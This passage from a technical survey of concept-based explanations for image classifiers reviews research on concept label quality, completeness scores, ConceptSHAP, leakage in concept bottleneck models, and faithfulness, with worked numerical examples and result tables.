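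The estimate needs no concept labels for the task's images, but it cannot detect a change in what a concept's name means. To compare the two datasets, Schmalwasser and colleagues matched "bill" in CUB with "beak" in Broden, and "upperparts" with "body". A bird's body includes its belly but its upperparts do not, so the second match changes the concept as well as the images.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed how much the choice of labelled images can change an explanation. They used three methods to explain a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden.

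The simplest method fits a weighted sum of the labelled concepts to the network's predictions. For an ice-hockey arena, the main concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For a cornfield, ADE20k gave "field", "plant", "sky" and "streetlight", while Pascal gave "tire", "sky", "dog", "water" and "signboard".

The second method, Network Dissection, labels individual neurons with concepts. It found 123 neurons that responded strongly to a concept in each of two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, but about half of them got very different labels from the two. One neuron was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Some mismatches could arise because a neuron responds to two concepts, but only seven of the mismatched neurons responded strongly to both of theirs.

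For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the CAVs of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both ADE20k and Pascal. The average cosine similarity between a concept's two CAVs was below 0.1, although each CAV separated its own dataset's images well. A CAV can separate the images by relying on whatever accompanies the concept in that dataset. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible.

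Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how closely any explanation built from these images could match the network. They retrained the network's last layer on each dataset to copy the network's own predictions. The copies agreed with the original on 63.7% of the Pascal images and 75.7% of the ADE20k images. An explanation limited to the labelled concepts is unlikely to agree more often, because it has less information than the full activations contain.

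They recommend concept images that resemble the network's training data. Few datasets have concept labels, however, so analysts often have little choice.

### When labels are wrong in a consistent way

Labelling the task's own images with an image–text model avoids this mismatch, but consistent mistakes in the labels can then distort the concepts.

Suppose a layer has one neuron for boats and one for water, each giving 1 or 0, and a dataset has equal numbers of four kinds of photograph. A labelling model gets "boat" right except that it also answers "boat" for every picture of empty water. That makes 25% of the labels wrong. Now suppose another model makes mistakes on a random 25% of all the pictures. Fitting a weighted sum to each set of labels, by minimising the squared error, gives

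consistent errors: 0.5 × boat + 0.5 × water + 0.25

random errors: 0.5 × boat + 0 × water + 0.25

| Photograph | Score after consistent errors | Score after random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Empty water | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Boat on land | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Field | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the random errors do no harm. They halve the weight for boats, which would be 1 with correct labels, but boats still score higher than everything else. After the consistent errors, empty water gets the same score as a boat on land, and no threshold can separate them. More photographs would not help, because their labels would contain the same error. Similarly, if a model always labels "sky" and "clouds" together, a projection trained on its labels will score a clear sky as cloudy.

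The general condition for a linear projection is that

average of (label given − true label) × activation

should be zero for every neuron. The projection then has the weights that it would have learned from correct labels. A mistake that tends to occur when a certain neuron is active makes the average for that neuron different from zero and moves the weights.

Schmalwasser and colleagues test this condition with two measures, the average size of the label errors and the errors' correlation with each neuron's activations. On Elements, the errors of all three labelling models correlated significantly with the activations, while the errors of randomly flipped labels did not. The same was true for the first 50 bird attributes in CUB.

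Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation, 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which makes it the best choice by this measure. But its bottleneck did worst when the head used the correct rule, so the correlation alone doesn't rank the models reliably. Both measures also need true concept labels for some images. Elements is probably an unusually hard test for these labelling models, because they learned from natural photographs and its pictures show geometric shapes on white backgrounds. VLG-CBM's concepts were much closer to human labels on bird photographs.

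### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the shower" suggests that the network recognises toilets and showers before it recognises bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by training linear classifiers for the concepts on the activations of a standard image network. They compared concepts and classes by normalised average precision. This score is high when a classifier ranks images of the concept or class above other images, and it adjusts for how common that concept or class is.

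The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes they explain. For CUB, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five most important concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". For each of ten scenes picked at random, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to learn than the scene.

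Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, a condition they consider necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Their argument is strongest for concepts that nobody can detect in the network's activations. But the scores depend on which network supplies the activations, and the bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues predicted the same bird attributes well. The low CUB score therefore shows that one general-purpose network encodes the attributes poorly, and a network trained on birds might encode them better.

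People also struggle to recognise some concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Some saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones they thought were present. An on-screen calculation turned their answers into scores for four scenes, and they chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. Others saw only example images for each scene.

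| Explanation | Concepts present that people found | Median time per image | Network's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not asked | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last column uses the scene that scored highest based on each person's answers. The researchers chose photographs for which correct answers would always give the network's prediction, so the mistakes in these rows came from misjudged concepts. A concept can score perfectly for the model and still mislead a reader who cannot see it in the picture.

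The workers also saw how closely explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the network, and chose the one they preferred. Of these workers, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts, compared with the 112 in the usual CUB bottleneck. They based this limit on the workers' preferences among the five options, and note that developers looking for faults in a model might accept longer lists.

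### Whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image

A "leg colour" score should depend on the bird's legs. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by making saliency maps for single concepts in concept bottleneck models trained on CUB. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and three kinds of saliency map all failed to highlight the leg for "leg colour". This happened with both joint and independent training. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that saliency maps may not suit this purpose, so the problem could be in the maps rather than the concepts.

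In their other experiment, which did not use saliency maps, they trained knee x-ray bottlenecks with a single concept and compared them with a model that received the concept's true value. The joint bottlenecks had a typical error between 0.44 and 0.50 grades, depending on the concept, while the model given the true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Because the joint bottlenecks' predicted concept value gave better grade predictions than the true value, it must contain information besides that concept, which is a case of leakage.

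Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, replaced saliency maps with a test that hides part of the picture. They blacked out the region that shows a concept and measured how much the concept's predicted value changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then blacked out the region of an unrelated concept. For a good detector, the change should be large in the first case and close to zero in the second. They used CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons:

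| Model | Birds: own region hidden | Birds: other region hidden | Objects: own region hidden | Objects: other region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 | not tested | not tested |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the bird images, hiding the tail changed the predicted tail colour hardly more than hiding another part did. Raman and colleagues suggest that the models infer the tail's colour from the head or body. They are fairly hopeful about the concept embedding and probabilistic models, because their concept values change little when an unrelated region is hidden. But these values also barely change when the concept's own region is hidden, so on the bird images the two models don't seem to rely on the right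 part any more than the others do.

CUB's species-wide labels probably encourage this, because a model can predict the label for a hidden tail only from the rest of the bird.

The problem can appear without any such incentive. Raman and colleagues made images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions, choosing each shape independently so that one position gave no information about another. Bottlenecks with three to seven layers learned the concepts perfectly. The researchers then searched for the changes outside a concept's region that would most alter its predicted value. These changes shifted the value by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the networks with seven layers. Because they can produce pictures unlike any real photograph, this test measures how far the score could go wrong. The masking test is closer to what happens in use.

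*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) adds training losses that push the model to derive each concept from the most relevant image regions. A language model proposes the concepts, each combining a part with an attribute. This approach suits "red beak" but not concepts such as "rainy", which Raman and colleagues also leave out of their tests.

### Concepts that occur together

Like the wheel classifier that may find metal instead, a concept predictor can rely on properties that usually accompany its concept. Raman and colleagues give a formula for how well a predictor can do without using the concept itself. Suppose s known values of other concepts each indicate the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, and each of these clues occurs in at least a share β of the images. A predictor based only on the clues can then have an error of at most

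α + (1 − β)ˢ

The second term is the chance that none of the clues occurs, if they occur independently. With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, so a "tail colour" predictor could be right 92% of the time without using the tail.

Training on more combinations of concepts reduces the problem. Raman and colleagues trained models on different shares of the concept combinations in their data, then compared the scores of images with the same true value for a concept. The largest differences between these scores shrank as the number of combinations grew, on the artificial images as well as on CUB and COCO.

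Correlated concepts can improve performance. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) tested concept embedding models on coloured handwritten digits. When colour and number were more strongly correlated, the models were more accurate and gained more from corrections, because the colour gave additional evidence about the number. This helps a user who only wants the right label, but a "seven" score that rises when the digit is red is a worse guide to whether the digit is a seven, and it will fail on data where sevens are blue.

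### Comparing explanations with human labels

In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) proposed three measures of how well concepts match human labels and applied them to post-hoc bottlenecks on CUB.

One measure is the cosine similarity between the head's weights for a concept across the 200 species and a table of which species have that concept. Many concepts scored near or below zero, and "black eye colour" scored −0.63. That score is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because black eyes are common among birds and do little to separate species, so an accurate head could give them almost any weight.

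A more direct measure is whether the concepts that contribute most to a prediction are in the picture. Aysel and colleagues multiplied each concept's score by its weight in the head and ranked the results. The top concept was present in 49.3% of the test images, and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. For an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". When they ranked the concepts by score alone, the top one was present in 84.3% of the images. Much of the error therefore came from using the head's weights to choose which concepts to show.

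The remaining measure tests whether a concept is active in the right place. CUB gives the centre of 12 body parts in each photograph, and Aysel and colleagues could match 89 of the 112 attributes to one of these parts. They mapped where each concept was most active and checked whether the most active twelfth of the image contained the centre of the matching part. For the top concept, it did 13.3% of the time, compared with about 8% for a region of that size placed at random. When they enlarged the region to half the image, it contained the centre 59.0% of the time, compared with 50% for a random half.

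Aysel and colleagues describe their measures as sanity checks, not tests of how useful an explanation is. They tested only one kind of bottleneck, and a model trained on labels for every image should do better.

### A "yellow belly" detector that responds to one species

Suppose a "yellow belly" score is high for every yellow warbler and low for every other bird, whatever its belly looks like. Suppose also that 100 photographs in a collection of 1,000 show yellow warblers with their bellies visible, and that no other bird in the collection has a yellow belly. The score makes no mistakes on this collection, so its concept quality there is perfect by the definition, even though most people would say that it detects warblers rather than yellow bellies.

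In a different collection, 20 of the 100 warbler photographs show the bird with its back to the camera, and 60 other photographs show goldfinches with yellow bellies. The detector still responds to all 100 warblers, but only 80 of them show a yellow belly, and it misses all 60 goldfinches. The same detector now finds 80 of 140 yellow bellies, or 57%, so its concept quality depends on the collection.

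The definition gives an ambiguous answer for the original collection because a score can track a property in two ways. It can agree with the property on every available image, or it can change when the property changes and everything else stays the same. Distinguishing the two requires images in which the belly varies independently of the species. Even the 20 warblers with their backs to the camera would not reveal the difference if every image of a species had the same labels. A measure of concept quality is therefore only as reliable as the images used to compute it.

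An analyst who has no such photographs can make them by repainting a warbler's belly grey or a sparrow's belly yellow, then check whether the score changes with the colour. Stammer and colleagues point out that a single comparison with CLIP can easily miss counterexamples to a name, whereas an agent such as MAIA can look for them with edits like these. As with the repainted zebra, a flaw in the edit could distort the result, so the result is more convincing when several different edits agree.

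## Whether the concepts account for the whole prediction

A concept score can measure exactly what its name describes and still explain little of a prediction. For example, a "stripes" score that is right for every photograph separates zebras and tigers from cows, but it cannot explain why a network chose zebra over tiger. Completeness measures how much of a model's output one can recover from the concepts alone. It is less informative than it seems, because concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves.

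### The completeness score

TCAV scores concepts one at a time, so an analyst can find ten important concepts without learning whether the ten are enough. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a layer's activations with concept scores and measured how much accuracy survived:

1. For each region of an image, multiply the activations by every concept vector and set small results to zero. A small result means only that the region does not resemble the concept.
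2. Train a function g that turns these concept scores back into activations.
3. Pass the rebuilt activations through the unchanged head and record the accuracy.

The completeness score is

η = (A_c − A_r) / (A_f − A_r)

The score is (A_c − A_r) / (A_f − A_r), where A_c is the best accuracy any function g can reach from the concept scores, A_f is the network's accuracy, and A_r is the accuracy of random guessing. If the network is 90% accurate, guessing gives 10% and the concepts give 74%, the score is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8, so the concepts preserve four fifths of the network's advantage over guessing. Nobody can try every g, so Yeh and colleagues approximated the best one by training a small network with 500 hidden units.

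Keeping the original head makes the result depend on the network under study. A newly trained classifier would measure how well the concepts predict the label, regardless of what the network does. But as Kůr and colleagues point out, the formula still compares predictions with the true labels, not with the network's outputs. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of the images, so a completeness of 1 does not guarantee that the concepts reproduce the network's individual predictions.

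The completeness score applies to a set of concepts and can change abruptly when one is missing. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of independent properties are present, each with a probability of one half. The full set of properties has a completeness of 1, but if any one is removed, the rest predict the answer no better than a coin toss and have a completeness of 0. TCAV can miss such concepts, because adding a property raises the output for half the inputs and lowers it for the other half.

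Yeh and colleagues also used completeness to find concepts. Their method adjusts the concept vectors and g together to make the predictions as accurate as possible, while keeping each vector close to some real image patches and different from the other vectors. They tested it on artificial pictures containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels, and asked participants to name the shape shared by the patches nearest to each discovered concept. Participants identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, but on average 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with a version of ACE.

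Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 on a collection of film reviews. The network only had to label reviews positive or negative, which takes one number, so a high score was easier to reach. The direction along which the head measures "positive" would be complete by itself, but it would not explain why the network judged a review positive. Completeness therefore needs a separate check that the concepts are understandable, which is why Yeh and colleagues added the conditions on the vectors.

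### Dividing the score among the concepts

ConceptSHAP, also from Yeh and colleagues, divides the completeness score among the concepts with a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. For m concepts, the share of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ over S of [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S and i) − η(S)]

S runs over every set of the other concepts, including the empty set, and |S| is its size. In words, one adds the concepts one by one in a random order, and sᵢ is the average rise in completeness when concept i joins. Suppose stripes alone have a completeness of 0.6, hooves alone 0.4, and both together 0.8:

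| Order | Stripes add | Hooves add |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, then hooves | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hooves, then stripes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average (ConceptSHAP) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The shares add up to the total of 0.8. Two concepts that contribute equally to every set get equal shares, and a concept that never changes the completeness gets a share of zero. If a completeness score is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties.

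A concept with a small share can still be informative. If "striped" and "has stripes" each have a completeness of 0.6, and using both doesn't raise it, each gets a share of 0.3. The exact calculation is also impractical for long lists because it covers every possible set of concepts. Yeh and colleagues found 53 concepts for Animals with Attributes, which can form about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets.

Computing the completeness on only one class's images identifies the concepts that matter for that class. A concept whose nearest patches showed grass was important for the squirrel, rabbit and bobcat classes.

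For the film reviews, ConceptSHAP gave 0.280 and 0.306 to the two negative concepts, and 0.174 and 0.141 to the two positive ones. These add up to 0.90 rather than 0.97, so at least one published figure is probably approximate. Yeh and colleagues then appended text typical of each concept to every test review. Text from the concept with the most direct criticism, such as "wasting my time", lowered the average output from 0.516 to 0.103. Text from the other negative concept lowered it only to 0.364, although that concept had the larger ConceptSHAP value. They suspect that this concept helps the model recognise mildly negative reviews. Concepts can therefore rank differently by their effect on the output than by their contribution to completeness.

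### What a small rebuilding error guarantees

Most discovery methods minimise the error in rebuilding the activations from a dictionary and never compute completeness. Kůr and colleagues connect the two through three errors, each a root mean square over the images:

- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original and the rebuilt activations.
- The fidelity error is the difference between the network's output and the output that its head gives for the rebuilt activations.
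- The completeness error is the smallest difference from the network's output that any function of the concept scores could achieve.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The left inequality holds because rebuilding the activations from the concept scores and then applying the head is one function of those scores, and the best such function does at least as well. In the right inequality, L is the head's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the head can magnify a change in the activations. For a class score that is a weighted sum, L is the length of the weight vector. If the zebra score is 3 × stripes − 1 × grass, L is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16, so a reconstruction error of 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.32.

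The real error is often much smaller than the bound. If the rebuilt activations are wrong by 0.1 for stripes and 0.3 for grass, the bound allows an error of 1, but the score changes by 3 × 0.1 − 0.3 = 0. Kůr and colleagues compared the fidelity error with the bound on a ResNet-50, using five discovery methods and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The error was about a quarter of the bound at the layer before the final one and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Training new heads on the concept scores reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the fidelity error is a good estimate of the completeness error, at least for this network.

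An explanation often lists a contribution for each concept, and readers expect the contributions to add up to the prediction. They do when the decoder and the head are both weighted sums, apart from a fixed starting value, and the decoder rebuilds the activations exactly. Each concept then contributes its score multiplied by a fixed weight. If the rebuilding is inexact, the contributions add up to the prediction for the rebuilt activations instead. Suppose a dictionary has a single direction, for stripes, and the activations are 3 for stripes and 1 for grass. The network's zebra score is 8, with 9 from stripes and −1 from grass. The rebuilt activations lack the grass, so the only contribution is the 9 from stripes, and the missing −1 is the fidelity error.

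With a nonlinear head, the contributions may not add up to the prediction even if the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose the head computes stripes × hooves and both are 1, so the output is 1. Adding either concept alone to an empty input leaves the output at 0, so the contributions total 0. Removing either concept from the full input lowers the output by 1, so the contributions total 2. Kůr and colleagues prove an upper bound on this error too, but with a nonlinear decoder the bound was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual error. The same problem arises with probabilities, because converting class scores into probabilities is nonlinear.

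None of these proofs depends on what the directions represent. If an analyst declares every neuron a concept, the reconstruction error is zero and all the guarantees hold, although nobody can say what the neurons represent. The guarantees also hold for the two stripes-and-grass dictionaries, which give conflicting explanations, and for random projections that preserve the activations. Kůr and colleagues therefore leave the meaning of concepts to a separate evaluation.

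### How leakage inflates completeness

Suppose half the photographs show one bird species and half show another, both species have red wings, and "red wing" is the only concept. Its true value is 1 for every photograph, so a head that receives the true values can only guess the species, and the concept's completeness is 0.

A jointly trained bottleneck might output a "red wing" score of 0.95 for species A and 0.85 for species B. Both values count as "red", so the concept accuracy is perfect. But a head that computes 100 × score − 90 gives 5 for species A and −5 for species B, and classifies every bird correctly. The completeness calculated from these scores is 1. The head uses the difference between 0.95 and 0.85 to predict the label. This difference is leakage, which is information in the concept scores beyond the concepts themselves. The explanation "species A, because its wing is red"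 would be wrong, since species B has red wings too.

Leakage can also cause a true correction to make the prediction wrong. If a birdwatcher confirms that a species B bird has red wings and sets the score to 1, the head computes 10 and changes its answer from species B, which was correct, to species A.

Espinosa Zarlenga gives formal conditions in terms of mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. With Ĉᵢ for the score of concept i, Cᵢ for its true value and Y for the label, leakage takes two forms:

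I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y) (task leakage)

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) (leakage between concepts i and j)

In the bird example, the score contains one bit of information about the species and the true value contains none. Whether this counts as leakage depends on how the concept is defined. If species B has paler wings and "red" is a matter of degree, a true value of 0.85 could be correct, and the same scores would involve no leakage.

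### The first experiments on leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues had attributed leakage to joint training, which rewards concept scores for helping to predict the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also occurs when the concept predictor is trained without the labels. They removed all fours and fives from a collection of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so the true values were "no" for every image. They then froze this network and trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. The head was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

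The probabilities are informative because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". A nine might get a slightly higher probability than a zero, even though neither is a four, and the head can use such differences.

Meaningless concepts leak too. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with random flat boundaries and called each side of a boundary a concept. They trained one head on the yes-or-no values and another on the predicted probabilities, again to tell odd from even:

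| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that used the pixels directly reached 99%. The gap between the columns measures the leakage, and it grows from 3 points to 14 as the number of concepts increases. Sinha and Zhang's survey reports that yes-or-no values leak more than graded ones, but in these results the graded values leak more. The yes-or-no values still do far better than guessing. Mahinpei and colleagues count this as leakage too, but the definition used here does not, because the values contain nothing but the concepts.

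Another experiment left out a concept that the label depended on. Each case had three random numbers, and the label was "yes" if at least two of them were positive. The concepts "x is positive" and "y is positive" determine the label when they agree, which happens half the time. Otherwise the label depends on the third number, so the two concepts alone allow an accuracy of at most 75%. A jointly trained bottleneck with only these two concepts was over 90% accurate. Each of its two scores predicted whether the third number was positive, with a probability of about 0.75 of ranking a positive case above a negative one. Since the three numbers were independent, a score that encoded only its own concept would have given 0.5. Adding an unlabelled score to the bottleneck did not fix this, because that score did not consistently encode the missing concept.

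The amount of leakage also depends on design details, so a bottleneck's accuracy depends on more than its concept list. On an artificial dataset, Mahinpei and colleagues predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy from the true concept values and 95.9% from the concept predictor's raw outputs. When they squeezed those outputs into the range from 0 to 1, the accuracy was 89.5%.

One remedy for leakage is to round the scores to 0 or 1, which gives "hard" concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tests this on two artificial datasets whose concepts are useless for predicting the label. Accuracy was high with graded scores and fell to about 50% with hard ones, as it should. Averaging graded scores over several runs of the network let the leakage back in.

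Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, identified two reasons why hard concepts predict the label less well than graded ones. The concept list lacks necessary information, and the concept predictors are too simple. To supply the missing information, they added a side channel, which also carries hard values. To improve the predictors, they let each concept depend on those predicted before it. If a wing is equally likely to be red or orange, two independent predictions would produce "both" or "neither" half the time, while a predictor for orange that receives the answer for red can give the opposite answer. When a user corrects one concept, the model also updates the others by sampling.

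### Measuring and removing leakage

In practice, the scores are continuous, so researchers can only estimate their mutual information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) withholds some known properties from the concept list and checks whether the model's internal concept numbers reveal them anyway. Let N be a withheld property, C the true concept values, Z the model's numbers and H the remaining uncertainty. The measure is

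(H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)) / H(N)

The measure gives the share of the uncertainty about N that the model's numbers, Z, remove beyond what the true concepts, C, remove. The paper estimates it by training one classifier on C alone and another on both C and Z.

The same work traces leakage to a gap in the usual training objective, which rewards each number for containing its concept and never penalises it for containing anything else. Its remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds such a penalty. For yes-or-no concepts this is in effect

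γ × Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where zⱼ is the number for concept j, tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the strength. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number. In the red-wing example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 correspond to raw scores of 2.94 and 1.73. The noise alone would reduce the head's accuracy from 100% to about 73%. If the penalty then moves both scores to 3, the head can only guess.

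The table compares the leakage measure with task accuracy. The hard bottleneck in the table uses Havasi and colleagues' dependent predictions. MPI3D contains pictures of objects on a robot arm, and the task is to name the object's shape from concepts that predict it poorly.

| Model | MPI3D: leakage | MPI3D: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leakage | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
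| Network without concepts | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Hard bottleneck | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 68.9% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal bottleneck, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, leakage accounted for about 75 points of the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy. On the other two datasets, hard concepts reduced accuracy by 2 to 5 points. When the concept predictor and the head train independently, they cannot adapt to each other, which *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) gives as a reason for such losses.

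The hard bottleneck's measured leakage is as high as the ordinary bottleneck's because the measure covers the numbers inside the model before rounding, which the hard bottleneck's head never receives. The minimal bottleneck removed all the measured leakage on MPI3D but hardly any on CIFAR-10, where it still lost accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck* acknowledges that full removal is difficult for varied images. On the birds, the minimal bottleneck's concept accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%.

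Users cannot compute this measure outside an experiment because they have no labels for the properties missing from the list. An impurity score is a possible substitute. It compares how well one concept's score predicts another concept with how well the first concept's true values predict it. Across five datasets, its rank correlation with the measured leakage was between 0.66 and 0.90. However, it can detect only leakage between listed concepts, so it does not work for the red-wing model, which has just one.

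### Bottlenecks that reduce to a single layer

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a related fault in bottlenecks that get their concept scores from image–text models. Many of them, including the label-free bottleneck, compute the concept scores as a weighted sum of the activations a and the class scores as a weighted sum of the concept scores. The two steps are then equivalent to one:

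W_f (W_c a) = (W_f W_c) a

W_c holds the weights for the concepts, and W_f holds the weights for the classes. With enough concepts, the head can learn a W_f whose product with W_c equals the weights of an ordinary linear classifier, as with random projections. Tapli and colleagues reached over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with random strings of letters as concepts, and again with terms from Roman law, where the leading concepts for one photograph included "jurisprudentes".

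They change three things:

- They insert a step that sets negative numbers to zero between two layers of the concept predictor, so that the weights no longer multiply into a single grid.
- They train the head to imitate a linear classifier on the activations, to recover some of the lost accuracy.
- They score a concept list before training any bottleneck. An image–text model compares each image with every phrase, and a formula turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1. The score is their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when a few concepts stand out.

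With four concepts and natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.17 for probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.39 for four equal probabilities. A version for classes averages the image scores within each class before calculating entropy, which favours concepts typical of a class over ones that merely appear in the pictures. Low entropy does not guarantee relevance, since a list can contain one phrase that fits every photograph.

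Tapli and colleagues say that the extra step makes accuracy reflect the relevance of the concepts. The step prevents the exact collapse into one grid, but it probably doesn't stop all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues' concept predictors already contained such steps, and their 100 random concepts still gave 92.4% accuracy.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should not try to remove all leakage, because most concept lists are incomplete. A model cannot reliably recognise reptiles if its list lacks "scales", and people rarely know in advance every concept a task needs. Lists from language models help only if words can describe the concepts and an image–text model can recognise them. When Espinosa Zarlenga shortened the list of bird attributes, the bottlenecks that limit leakage lost the most accuracy.

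The proposal of "benign leakage" is therefore to supply information missing from the concept list without interfering with corrections. The strongest evidence for it is that the model trained to predict well from corrected concepts benefited from corrections despite its large side channel. So leakage doesn't always make corrections unreliable, although correcting only some of the concepts can still do harm.

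Espinosa Zarlenga also replies to the objection that leakage makes a model uninterpretable. The reply is that nobody can test this claim without an agreed measure of interpretability, and that if the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The second argument is weaker. If a head receives only zeros and ones, a reader can recompute every prediction from the listed concepts, even when those concepts are not enough to determine the true label. Such a model makes more mistakes than a leaky one, but the leaky model's predictions depend partly on information outside the listed concepts.

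On the nine-attribute version of Animals with Attributes 2, a linear classifier on the true attributes reached 76.2% accuracy and the standard network reached 92.5%. Guessing among the 50 classes gives about 2%, so completeness is roughly (0.762 − 0.02) / (0.925 − 0.02) = 0.82. A concept embedding model with the same nine attributes nearly matched the standard network, but most of its gain over the linear classifier came from unnamed information. This tradeoff is reasonable if correct labels matter most, but someone who has to justify each decision might prefer the less accurate linear classifier.

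Leaked information can also include a shortcut, such as the presence of a ruler beside a skin lesion. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern but regards it as a general problem of neural networks, since an ordinary classifier can rely on the ruler too. That is true, but a concept model should make such a shortcut easier to find. If the score for "irregular border" also encodes the ruler's presence, a doctor who reads the explanation will see only a plausible medical reason.

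## Whether the explanation matches what the model does

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction. For example, an explanation that cites a skin lesion's irregular border is unfaithful if the model relied on a ruler beside the lesion, even if the border is irregular.

### How faithfulness differs from concept quality and completeness

Suppose a network computes its zebra score from two internal numbers that track stripes and hooves accurately:

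zebra score = 2 × stripes + 3 × hooves

Suppose also that in all the available photographs, hoofed animals graze and other animals do not. Here are four possible explanations of the network's scores:

| Explanation | Concept quality | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × stripes + 3 × grazes, using a separate and accurate grazing detector | High | High | Low, because the network does not use grazing |
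| 3 × stripes + 2 × hooves | High | High | Low, because the weights are wrong |
| "Hooves add 3", with no mention of stripes | High | Partial | High for the one contribution it covers |
| The network's own two numbers and weights, with the names swapped | Low | High | High for the numbers, but the names mislead |

Completeness is high in the second row because it depends only on whether some function of the concepts recovers the output, not on the weights in the explanation.

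The error in the grazing explanation is the hardest to detect, because the explanation gives the same score as the network for every available photograph. Only an animal such as a pig would reveal the error, since the network gives a pig 3 points and the explanation gives it 0.

### Four kinds of test

Researchers can rarely read the true formula off a network, so they test explanations indirectly. Each test depends on a premise that may not hold:

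| Test | Procedure | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove a concept and see whether the prediction falls | The removal takes away that concept and nothing else, and the model behaves normally on what is left |
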